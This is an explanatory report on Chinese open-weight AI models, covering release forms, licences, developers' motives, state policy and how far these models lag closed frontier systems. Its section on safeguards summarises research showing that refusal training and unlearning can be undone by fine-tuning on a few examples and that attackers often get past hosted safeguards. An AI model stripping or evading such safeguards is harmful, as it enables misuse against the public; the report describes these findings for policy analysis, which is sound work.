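# Chinese open-weight AI models and the spread of near-frontier capability

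## What does a developer give away when it publishes a model's weights?

When a developer releases an open-weight AI model, anyone can download its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Since 2024, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released many of their strongest models this way. The leading American developers keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers and sell access over the internet, though OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some weaker models.

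Publication lets universities, small firms and poorer countries use and study systems they could never afford to build. It also lets everyone else use them without being observed. Much of the dispute over the Chinese releases is about this unobserved use and how close the published models come to the frontier, the highest capability any existing model has reached. If they come close, many more actors may have the means to contribute to a catastrophe, meaning mass death, the collapse of critical systems or a lasting loss of human control. The number of such actors depends a good deal on what a handful of companies decide to release and in what form.

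### Training a model and running one

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares a model's weights to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm turns until the model predicts text well. Most of the turning happens in the first stage, pre-training, when developers run an enormous body of text through the model and correct its guesses about what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a second, cheaper stage, post-training, developers train the model to follow instructions, reason at length and refuse some requests, and they end up with a file containing the finished weights.

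Running the model, which the field calls inference, means loading that file into the memory of one or more chips and passing text through it. This takes far less computation than training, as a rough calculation shows. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, of which only 49 billion are used to process any one token (a word or a piece of a word), and which was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, and inference takes two. Pre-training therefore took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion operations, close to 10²⁵, while writing one new token takes about 98 billion. A single copy would have to write 99 trillion tokens to use as much computation as its pre-training did, which would take more than 60,000 years at 50 tokens a second. The calculation leaves out the extra work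 that long texts require, as well as post-training and failed experiments, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the scale is right.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model, took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 240 years on one chip. The finished model runs on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. Serving millions of customers at once requires many copies, but a holder, meaning an actor with the weights and the hardware to run them, may want only one.

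A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore gives away the result of expensive training, but anyone who wants to repeat that training still needs the chips, data and expertise.

### What others can do with the file

Anyone who has the weights can change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. This can fit the model to a purpose such as legal drafting, or to a language that the developer neglected. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that the original training produced, so it can add skills or remove habits, including the habit of refusing harmful requests.

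Compression makes a model cheaper to run. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits; rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits shrinks the file almost in proportion, usually with some loss of accuracy. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B at 51.8 GiB with 16-bit weights and 28.8 GiB with 8-bit weights. Anyone can compress a published model, but some developers now do it before release. OpenAI stored most of gpt-oss-120b at 4.25 bits a weight, so it fits on one chip. DeepSeek did something similar with the smaller V4 model, Flash, and *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes how engineers got it running on one server with four accelerators. At 16 bits, its 284 billion weights would not have fit in those accelerators' memory.

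Any model that somebody makes by further training, compressing or merging a published one is a derivative. Many Chinese laboratories started out by building on Llama, the open-weight family from Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Merging means combining the weights of several versions of a model, and it can be startlingly cheap: the K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, a group at a university in Abu Dhabi, trained five specialist versions of its largest model and merged them in a few minutes, keeping most of what each had gained. Derivatives also spare people work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that ordinary users have no need to strip out a model's safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and upload the result for them. (The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation,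 and Z.ai, which has an obvious interest in the subject.)

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities. It doesn't require the teacher's weights, so it also works on closed models, whose weights stay with the developer. In January 2025 DeepSeek published versions of Alibaba's Qwen that it had trained on the outputs of its own R1. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Distillation can't by itself push the frontier forward, because someone must first build the teacher. How much Chinese developers have relied on distilling American models is disputed.

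### The forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) also rejects open versus closed as a false choice. The table below also uses a scale of access, but it separates out the licences, which determine what someone who has the weights may lawfully do with them.

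| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the trainer can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff | Monitor, refuse, update, withdraw | Nothing lost, short of theft |
| Access for vetted partners | Organisations it has picked | Monitor, refuse, update, withdraw | Keep the model's abilities to itself |
| Hosted access | Anyone who signs up to a website, app or programming interface | Monitor, refuse, update, withdraw | Reliably stop customers from training other models on the outputs |
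| Weights under a restrictive licence | Anyone with the hardware | Sue over forbidden uses; offer a newer version | Monitor, refuse, impose an update, withdraw |
| Weights under a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0) | Anyone with the hardware | Offer a newer version | All of the above, and also object in law to most uses |
| Full open source | Anyone with the hardware, who can also study or repeat the training | Offer a newer version | All of the above, and also keep its data and methods private |

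These forms make a gradient for research and commerce, but nearly all the control a developer loses is lost in the step from hosted access to downloadable weights. A company that hosts its model can log each request, close an account, or replace the model for everybody overnight. Once the weights are out, it keeps those powers only over the customers of its own service, if it runs one. It also can't choose who gets access, because, as Tse and colleagues observe, one release exposes the model to hobbyists, professional teams and well-funded organisations all at once.

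Licences also matter, but less. A restrictive licence, such as the one Meta attached to Llama, sets conditions on use. A company with lawyers and a reputation has reason to comply, but a criminal can ignore it. The restrictions also tend to get lost because people who upload derivatives do not reliably carry them over. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences have few conditions to lose, since they require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notices with the copies.

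Most downloadable models are released without their training code and data, so they are not fully open source. Politicians and journalists often call them "open source" anyway, a habit that the computer scientist James Landay complained about to Scientific American. *K2-Horizon* describes a fully open release, in which the K2 Team published the final weights of six models along with 380 checkpoints saved during training, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs and 17 repositories of code. Outsiders can check what went into such a model, whereas with weights alone they can test how a model behaves but have to trust the developer's account of how it was trained. A fully open release also shows rivals how to build the model, though this helps only rivals with the chips to do so.

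A model can pass through several of these forms. Z.ai first let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, as Tse and colleagues describe. The company could still have stopped at either earlier stage. Vetted access sometimes includes the weights, however, and the developer then depends on contracts and each partner's security. Once a model's weights are public, the model stays open, although a firm can build a closed product from it, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, has noted.

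### Why nobody can take the weights back

Weights are a file, and each copy works as well as the first. Sites for sharing models and code, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, which seems fair. But deletion does not remove copies that people have stored on their own machines or posted elsewhere, and a motivated actor can find one. Graham Webster (2026) similarly argues in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that companies might take down old releases to comply formally with a possible order from Beijing, but that this would have no practical effect.

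A developer that publishes its model's weights also gives up the ability to fix a flaw for every user at once, as it could if it hosted the model itself. It can only release a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. Products that still use the old version keep the flaw.

A published model can become more capable after release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computation when the model runs, and anyone who has the weights can do both. The developer therefore has only one chance, before release, to assess a model that strangers may later make stronger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes the pre-release stage for this reason. OpenAI tried to address the problem before publishing gpt-oss-120b by fine-tuning its own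 copies for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous the model could become.

Stealing a closed model's weights would have much the same effect as publishing them, except that no one would have weighed the risk of release first. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed.

### Which safeguards survive a download

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are built into the weights. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they may filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Whoever hosts the model on their servers can add others, including programs that scan requests and replies, identity checks on customers, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and account bans. Hosts combine safeguards because any one of them can fail. Even so, the second key update to the *International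 AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

The only safeguards that come with a model's weights are those trained into them. OpenAI called its document a model card rather than a system card because other people would be building the systems, and it warned that some of them would need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. A developer can publish a filtering program alongside the weights, and a company that hosts another developer's model can screen requests and monitor its customers. Someone running the model privately can leave all of these protections off.

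A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but a determined user can remove it. Tse and colleagues collect the evidence. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo the training, and an attacker can prompt the model itself to write those examples. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals. Developers have also tried to make trained models forget dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning, but researchers have broken leading versions of it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

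Filtering the training data resists hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers add after training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though it may also deprive the model of some useful knowledge. Someone who has the weights can still supply the missing information later, in the prompt or through a search tool, and a capable model may be able to use it.

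Fine-tuning can also override the safety training of a hosted model. Some developers let customers fine-tune models through their service, as OpenAI has with GPT-5, but the host can inspect a job and refuse to run it.

### Who tests the models

Much of the independent evidence about these models comes from three organisations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is the US government's testing body for AI. The UK AI Security Institute, its British counterpart, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and also published the 2026 safety report, as Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* notes. Epoch AI is a research institute outside government. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks (standardised tests for models) into a single scale, which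 makes it possible to estimate the lag between a capability's first appearance in any model and its first appearance in an open-weight one.

CAISI answers to a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival. That is a reason to compare its findings on Chinese models with those of others, but hardly a reason to discard them. Epoch has no such tie, but its index of general benchmarks measures overall ability. Two models with the same score may differ greatly in how much they could help someone attack a computer network or make a pathogen.

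## Which Chinese developers publish weights, and why?

Stanford HAI found that more than a dozen Chinese organisations were publishing powerful models by the end of 2025, but most of the debate is about four of them. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which funds it. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes GLM. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in both Moonshot and Z.ai, so Alibaba benefits even when one of these competitors beats it. State bodies have also invested in Z.ai.

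The four developers have never had a common policy on which models to publish, how soon, or on what terms, and each has changed its own policy at least once.

### The main releases

DeepSeek published its V2 model in May 2024, and Alibaba published Qwen2 a month later. The table starts with DeepSeek's V3, published at the end of 2024, and lists the largest model from each main release since then.

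| Developer | Model | Weights published | Total weights (active per token) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | 26 December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | Custom |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | MIT |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro (preview) | 23 April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | MIT |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
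| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 | By 8 September 2026 | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | Custom |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | MIT with one added condition |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (about 50 billion) | Custom |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | 355 billion (32 billion) | MIT |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | MIT |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 753 billion (40 billion) | MIT |
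| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 25 August 2026 | 753 billion (40 billion) | Custom |

The largest published model grew about fourfold in the eighteen months between R1 and K3. The K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That is about 4.5 bits a weight, so Moonshot had evidently compressed the model before release. DeepSeek first released V4 as a preview, which NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) dates to 23 April. It later replaced the preview with an official version, also under the MIT licence, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*.

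Unlike the startups, which each put their effort into one flagship and published it, Alibaba published a range of models (Qwen3 came in eight sizes, the smallest with 0.6 billion weights) but kept its very largest ones closed. By early September 2026 it had begun to publish those too, with a 2.4-trillion-weight version of Qwen3.8. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, part of a newsletter series on open releases, called this "rather surprising" and judged the model weaker than others of its size.

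Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, yet in June 2025 the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family. Smaller firms such as MiniMax and StepFun also publish weights, as does the phone maker Xiaomi. Tencent's models have grown with each generation, and its Hy4-preview has 770 billion weights, according to 0dev's *Latest Open Artifacts*. Brand and Lambert found that it reasons for longer than it needs to, but said the finished version might compete with the best open models.

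### Looser licences, then tighter ones

DeepSeek released V3 under a licence that restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Less than four weeks later, it released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Brand and Lambert credit R1 with leading many Chinese developers to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 during 2025. Alibaba, for example, had put restrictive terms on some of its Qwen2.5 models in 2024 but chose Apache 2.0 for Qwen3.

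Moonshot's licence for K2 was mostly the MIT licence, with an added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The K3 licence is much stricter. Businesses that sell access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if they and their affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) describes the K3 licence as a modified MIT licence, but Willison points out that the licence itself no longer uses that name. MiniMax also requires an agreement from users of its M3 model above a revenue threshold, and it prohibits some uses outright.

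Z.ai released the full GLM-5.3 under its own licence. The model's official Hugging Face record, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists the licence as "other" and names it "glm-5.3". *GLM-5.3*, a close reading by the technology company noze, found that the text follows the MIT licence almost word for word and adds one condition. Reports differ on the licence, understandably, because Z.ai published both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 321 billion weights, under the MIT licence.

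That condition applies to companies that sell inference or fine-tuning to others and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over any twelve months. They must pass a security review before using the model commercially, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies are exempt if they build the model into a specific feature of their own product or only relay requests to someone else's servers.

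Z.ai's clause is worded much like Moonshot's, but its revenue threshold is 500 times higher, so it affects only very large companies. Brand and Lambert object that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", though the Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law does define. The review has no published criteria, so under the licence it could be a real security check or a way to bargain with Amazon or Microsoft.

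DeepSeek has added no such conditions to V4. Google and Meta moved to the Apache 2.0 license for their open models in 2026, so some American models now have fewer license conditions than the strongest Chinese ones.

The licence clauses that Moonshot and Z.ai added apply to companies that sell access to the models, because a developer that publishes weights loses revenue to those companies. The clauses don't restrict private use of K3 or GLM-5.3, so they don't reduce the number of people and organisations that could hold the weights.

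### The eleven-day delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights two weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted time to test it and strengthen its safeguards before releasing the weights. In the meantime, only selected security partners and paying customers of Z.ai's own services had access.

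Z.ai had partly caused the problem itself. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* quotes Z.ai's statement that every gain came from post-training. During post-training, Z.ai had the model practise finding vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model also became much better at exploiting them, more so than Z.ai had intended. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent.

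The company argued that the same skill helps defenders. It reported that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects in work with Chinese security teams. The company also offered free scans to people who maintain open-source software.

Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, according to noze, and the creation date of the Hugging Face repository matches. That was a wait of eleven days. In July, Moonshot also took eleven days between launching K3 and publishing its weights. A gap of that length may be ordinary commercial practice, since it briefly makes the developer the only seller of its new model. However, Z.ai gave a safety reason and brought in outside testers.

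An eleven-day delay is long enough to run a set of tests and do some further refusal training, but it is short for fixing software. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing, which makes it hard to believe that it was seriously prepared to withhold the weights. GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so outsiders already had the base model and lacked only the later training.

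The DeepLearning.AI article contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of security exploits. Those companies can keep the requirement for as long as they like, an option Z.ai gave up when it published the weights.

### What a company gets for a free model

A company that publishes its model's weights earns nothing from the downloads, and competitors can sell access to the same model. Whoever funds the training must recover the cost or accept the loss. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution in India, cites an estimate of around $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026.

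The models may cost less than this. Kotasthane and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training R1, but that covers only the reasoning training added on top of V3, so it is a poor guide to the cost of building a model from scratch. A better argument for low costs is that Chinese laboratories save work by borrowing from one another. GLM-5.2, for instance, uses DeepSeek's form of sparse attention, a method that reduces the computation needed to process long texts. Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash uses a different attention method that came from Moonshot. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese startup 01.AI, compared the arrangement to a study group. This borrowing explains why the laboratories publish their methods, but a technical report would often be enough for that, so there must be some further reason for publishing the finished weights.

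#### Too few chips to serve everyone

US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips. Unlike training, serving a model takes chips for as long as it has customers, and the number of chips needed grows with the number of customers. A laboratory that can train a model but not serve it widely might therefore publish the weights and let others serve it. Moonshot may be one such laboratory. Leung reported in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* that demand surged within 48 hours. Seven companies were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, when Willison wrote about the weights on the day of their release.

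Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation. They argue that Chinese cloud companies have had too much inference capacity, and that standard inference doesn't need the newest chips. They also point out that Alibaba has the most chips of any Chinese cloud company and is the most prolific publisher of weights, the opposite of what one would expect if a chip shortage were the reason.

Alibaba is weaker evidence against the shortage theory than it looks. It had the most chips and published the most models, but for a long time it kept its largest models on its own servers, while startups with far fewer chips published their flagships. That is roughly what the shortage theory predicts. Idle capacity somewhere in China also doesn't guarantee that a startup can rent enough suitable chips in the week it launches a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Still, Meta had plenty of chips and faced no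 export controls when it published Llama, so a shortage is not the only reason companies publish. It probably matters for the startups and hardly at all for Alibaba.

#### Customers who won't send data to China

Publishing weights lets foreign customers use a Chinese model without trusting a Chinese host, though they still have to trust the developer that trained it. A foreign bank, for example, may refuse to send its records to a server in Beijing but be willing to run the model on its own machines. Z.ai has courted foreign users by advertising GLM-5.2 as having "no regional limits".

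GLM-5.3-Flash's developer first released it anonymously on OpenRouter, as a free service called Ox-Alpha. Users spent days guessing who had made it, and some suspected xAI or Google. Brand and Lambert see the anonymous release as a way to build excitement and to answer the suspicion that developers tune open models to do well on benchmarks. It also meant that people judged the model before they knew it was Chinese.

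Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, gave a commercial reason for publishing K2 in an August 2025 interview quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues. He said publishing did nothing to improve the base model but could help Moonshot find customers, such as a startup that wanted to build a legal assistant on K2. Distrust of Chinese hosting would increase that benefit, but the evidence that it led any of these companies to publish is circumstantial.

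#### Selling the computers underneath

Alibaba's motive is the easiest to document because its chairman, Joe Tsai, has explained it. Free models increase demand for AI, and their users need computing power for training and inference, which Alibaba sells. The company's cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the quarter to September 2025. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of this growth to developers who build on Qwen, which is plausible, but cloud companies that rely on closed models were also growing quickly.

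Tsai also said that companies which only make models struggle to earn money from open source. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no cloud of their own, and Stanford HAI says they work with clients on other companies' computers. DeepSeek has reportedly installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies were using adapted versions of its models, according to a report cited by Stanford HAI. It is unclear how much DeepSeek earns from this work.

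#### Reputation and recruits

Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection against competitors. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned his company respect. Stanford HAI reports that researchers at the Chinese laboratories see open releases as a way to gain credibility abroad. Credibility presumably helps with hiring, since good researchers like to publish work that others can use, but there is little direct evidence that the laboratories release weights to attract recruits.

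A founder can easily say such things, but DeepSeek's behaviour does fit what Liang said. The company has a hedge fund's backing and no cloud business to promote, and it kept the MIT licence for V4 while Moonshot and Z.ai were adding conditions to theirs.

#### Pressure on prices

If a free model is nearly as good as a closed one, the closed one's owner can't charge much more for it. This happens whether or not anyone intends it, but Kotasthane and colleagues list it among the motives for releasing weights and compare it to the business strategy of turning a competitor's main product into a cheap commodity. The price difference varies a lot, however. In one set of benchmarks reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the average task cost $0.68 with GLM-5.3 and $2.34 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but $0.84 with both Kimi K3 and xAI's closed model Grok 4.6. Most companies that offered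 K3 on its release day charged the same as Moonshot, so competition among hosts had not yet lowered the price.

Chinese developers also put pressure on one another. By early 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 820 language models, and their makers had been cutting prices sharply. After R1, customers had little reason to pay for a model no better than a free one. Stanford HAI notes that the success of permissive licences pushed other developers to release their models openly, and Baidu's switch to open weights looks like an example.

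#### Publishing while behind

In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, Yang had argued that closed models would eventually win because they attract talent and capital. He said that if he had a leading model, publishing it would probably be irrational, but "the laggards" might publish theirs to stir things up.

Yang's theory is that a company publishes freely while it is behind and becomes less generous as it catches up. It partly fits Moonshot and Z.ai, but doesn't fit DeepSeek at all. Moonshot published K2 in 2025 with one mild condition. In July 2026 its K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, as The Wire China reported. K3's licence required large hosts to negotiate. Z.ai added its licence clause to the first GLM model that matched K3 on a broad index of ability. Neither company stopped publishing, so Yang was wrong about that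 part or has changed his mind.

The new licences also count against some of the other explanations. A company that only wanted to drive down its competitors' prices, or only wanted others to serve its customers, would have little reason to make hosting harder. Moonshot seems to want other companies to host K3 and give it a share of what they earn from it.

### Is it a state strategy?

In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They concluded that open release is "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", and that Chinese developers have begun to make money from that dependence.

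The committees point out that the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They say leading developers can sustain heavy losses because they receive subsidised computing and support from state funds and state-owned shareholders. They cite the new licence terms as evidence that the cheap phase is ending. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reached a similar view in a March 2026 report, calling China's open-source approach "a coherent doctrine".

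The Chinese government encourages open source. Its national AI plan of 2017 favoured it, and its "AI Plus" policy of 2025, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, encourages academic institutions to consider open-source contributions when they assess performance. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI. In the same speech he announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a body of 29 countries, and promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Free models make such offers more attractive to governments that can't afford to build their own.

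The state has encouraged open models, but the order of events suggests that it followed the companies rather than directing them. DeepSeek had little or no direct state support when it developed its early models, according to Stanford HAI. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after V3 had made the company well known in the field. Kotasthane and colleagues also find no sign that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think R1's warm reception abroad persuaded the government that open models were useful to it. Stanford HAI found that the state had supported open models mostly by creating favourable conditions, such as through public research funding and education, and less through direct subsidies to developers. Some local governments have since offered more targeted help.

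Subsidies could keep models cheap without anyone in Beijing deciding who publishes what. Kotasthane and colleagues describe provincial vouchers that cover 20 to 50 per cent of cloud computing costs for training. They compare the result to China's solar panel and electric car industries, where cheap capital led many companies to overinvest and then fight over prices. Heavy losses by AI developers are evidence of the same overinvestment and price competition, but don't by themselves show a plan to make foreigners dependent on Chinese models.

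The licences also fit the committees' theory less well than the report implies. If the state were now exploiting a dependence it had built up, one would expect some consistency in the terms, but Moonshot's threshold is $20 million, Z.ai's is $10 billion and DeepSeek has none. The MIT licence is also poorly suited to locking users in, because a company that has downloaded R1 or GLM-5.2 can keep using it for free, whatever its developer later decides. Users could still come to depend on updates, or on a Chinese company that hosts the model for them. Stanford HAI gives the example of Huawei, which has offered DeepSeek's models through its cloud in South Africa. Dependence on a Chinese host is a real concern, but foreign buyers can avoid it by running the weights themselves or using a different host.

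Alibaba fits the committees' argument less well. If Beijing wanted the world to depend on Chinese models, the country's largest cloud company would be the obvious one to enlist, yet Alibaba kept its biggest models closed while the government was praising openness. This makes commercial sense, because Alibaba could publish smaller models to attract developers and charge for its best one.

The reason for Alibaba's change of course in 2026 is less clear. The change came less than two months after Xi's speech, which is consistent with government pressure, but competition could also explain it. Moonshot had recently published a larger model, and the model Alibaba gave away, under its own licence, performed worse than others of its size. Alibaba may therefore have had less to lose by publishing it.

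The committees' report has a classified annex, so they may have seen evidence that outsiders can't assess. On the public evidence, the companies published weights for business reasons that varied by firm, and the state made publishing easier and later found diplomatic uses for it.

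## How far behind the best closed models are the published ones?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best published models between four and eight months behind the best closed ones. Testers disagree partly because they use different tests and partly because they define catching up differently.

### How to measure a lag

To measure the lag, researchers choose a level of ability, usually a score on a set of tests. They then count the time between the release of the first model of any kind to reach that level and the release of the first open-weight model to do so.

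Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on 11 December 2025. The lag was 187 days, or just over six months. On cyber tasks alone, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February 2026, a lag of 131 days, or a little over four months.

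Other testers matched the same model to different closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares it with one Claude model on short tasks and another on a long simulated attack. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal project by yaroslavvb (2026), uses a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai itself placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The table shows the lag that each comparison implies, based on Epoch AI's list of release dates.

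| Yardstick | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Release date of that model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Claude Opus 4.7, or slightly better | 16 April 2026 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
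| CAISI, all tests | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

So a single model was anywhere from two months to nearly seven behind, depending on who was measuring and what they measured.

A lag also applies only to the level the open model has reached. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and nobody could yet say how long an open model would take to get there. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, told Elon Musk in June that the company could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). If he is right, the lag for that level will be around six months.

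### The main estimates

The shortest of the well-known estimates, from Epoch AI, is an average lag of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and measured the time since the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better.

The result depends heavily on how Epoch defined "significantly". Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. This test is lenient because the scores are noisy. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

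Epoch also measured the gap in points. It averaged 8, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That comparison suggests a gap considerably longer than four months, though one company's pace is only a rough guide to the frontier's.

In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the average at three months for the period since January 2023. The change from three months to four is too small to draw conclusions from. Results from WeirdML, a separate benchmark, suggest that the lag was once much longer. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Meta's Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek's R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model but did not fully match it.

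Epoch has also compared countries and found Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a roughly seven-month American lead as consistent with existing estimates. Epoch's seven-month and four-month figures are compatible, even though the best open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese. The comparison of countries goes back to 2023, when Meta published many of the best open models, and the four-month figure depends on the lenient rule for ties. With the stricter rule, the two figures differ by only a month.

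#### CAISI's exam method

CAISI tends to find longer lags. It borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each subject area equal weight. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

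On this scale, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points in May 2026, compared with 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI judged V4 similar to GPT-5 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

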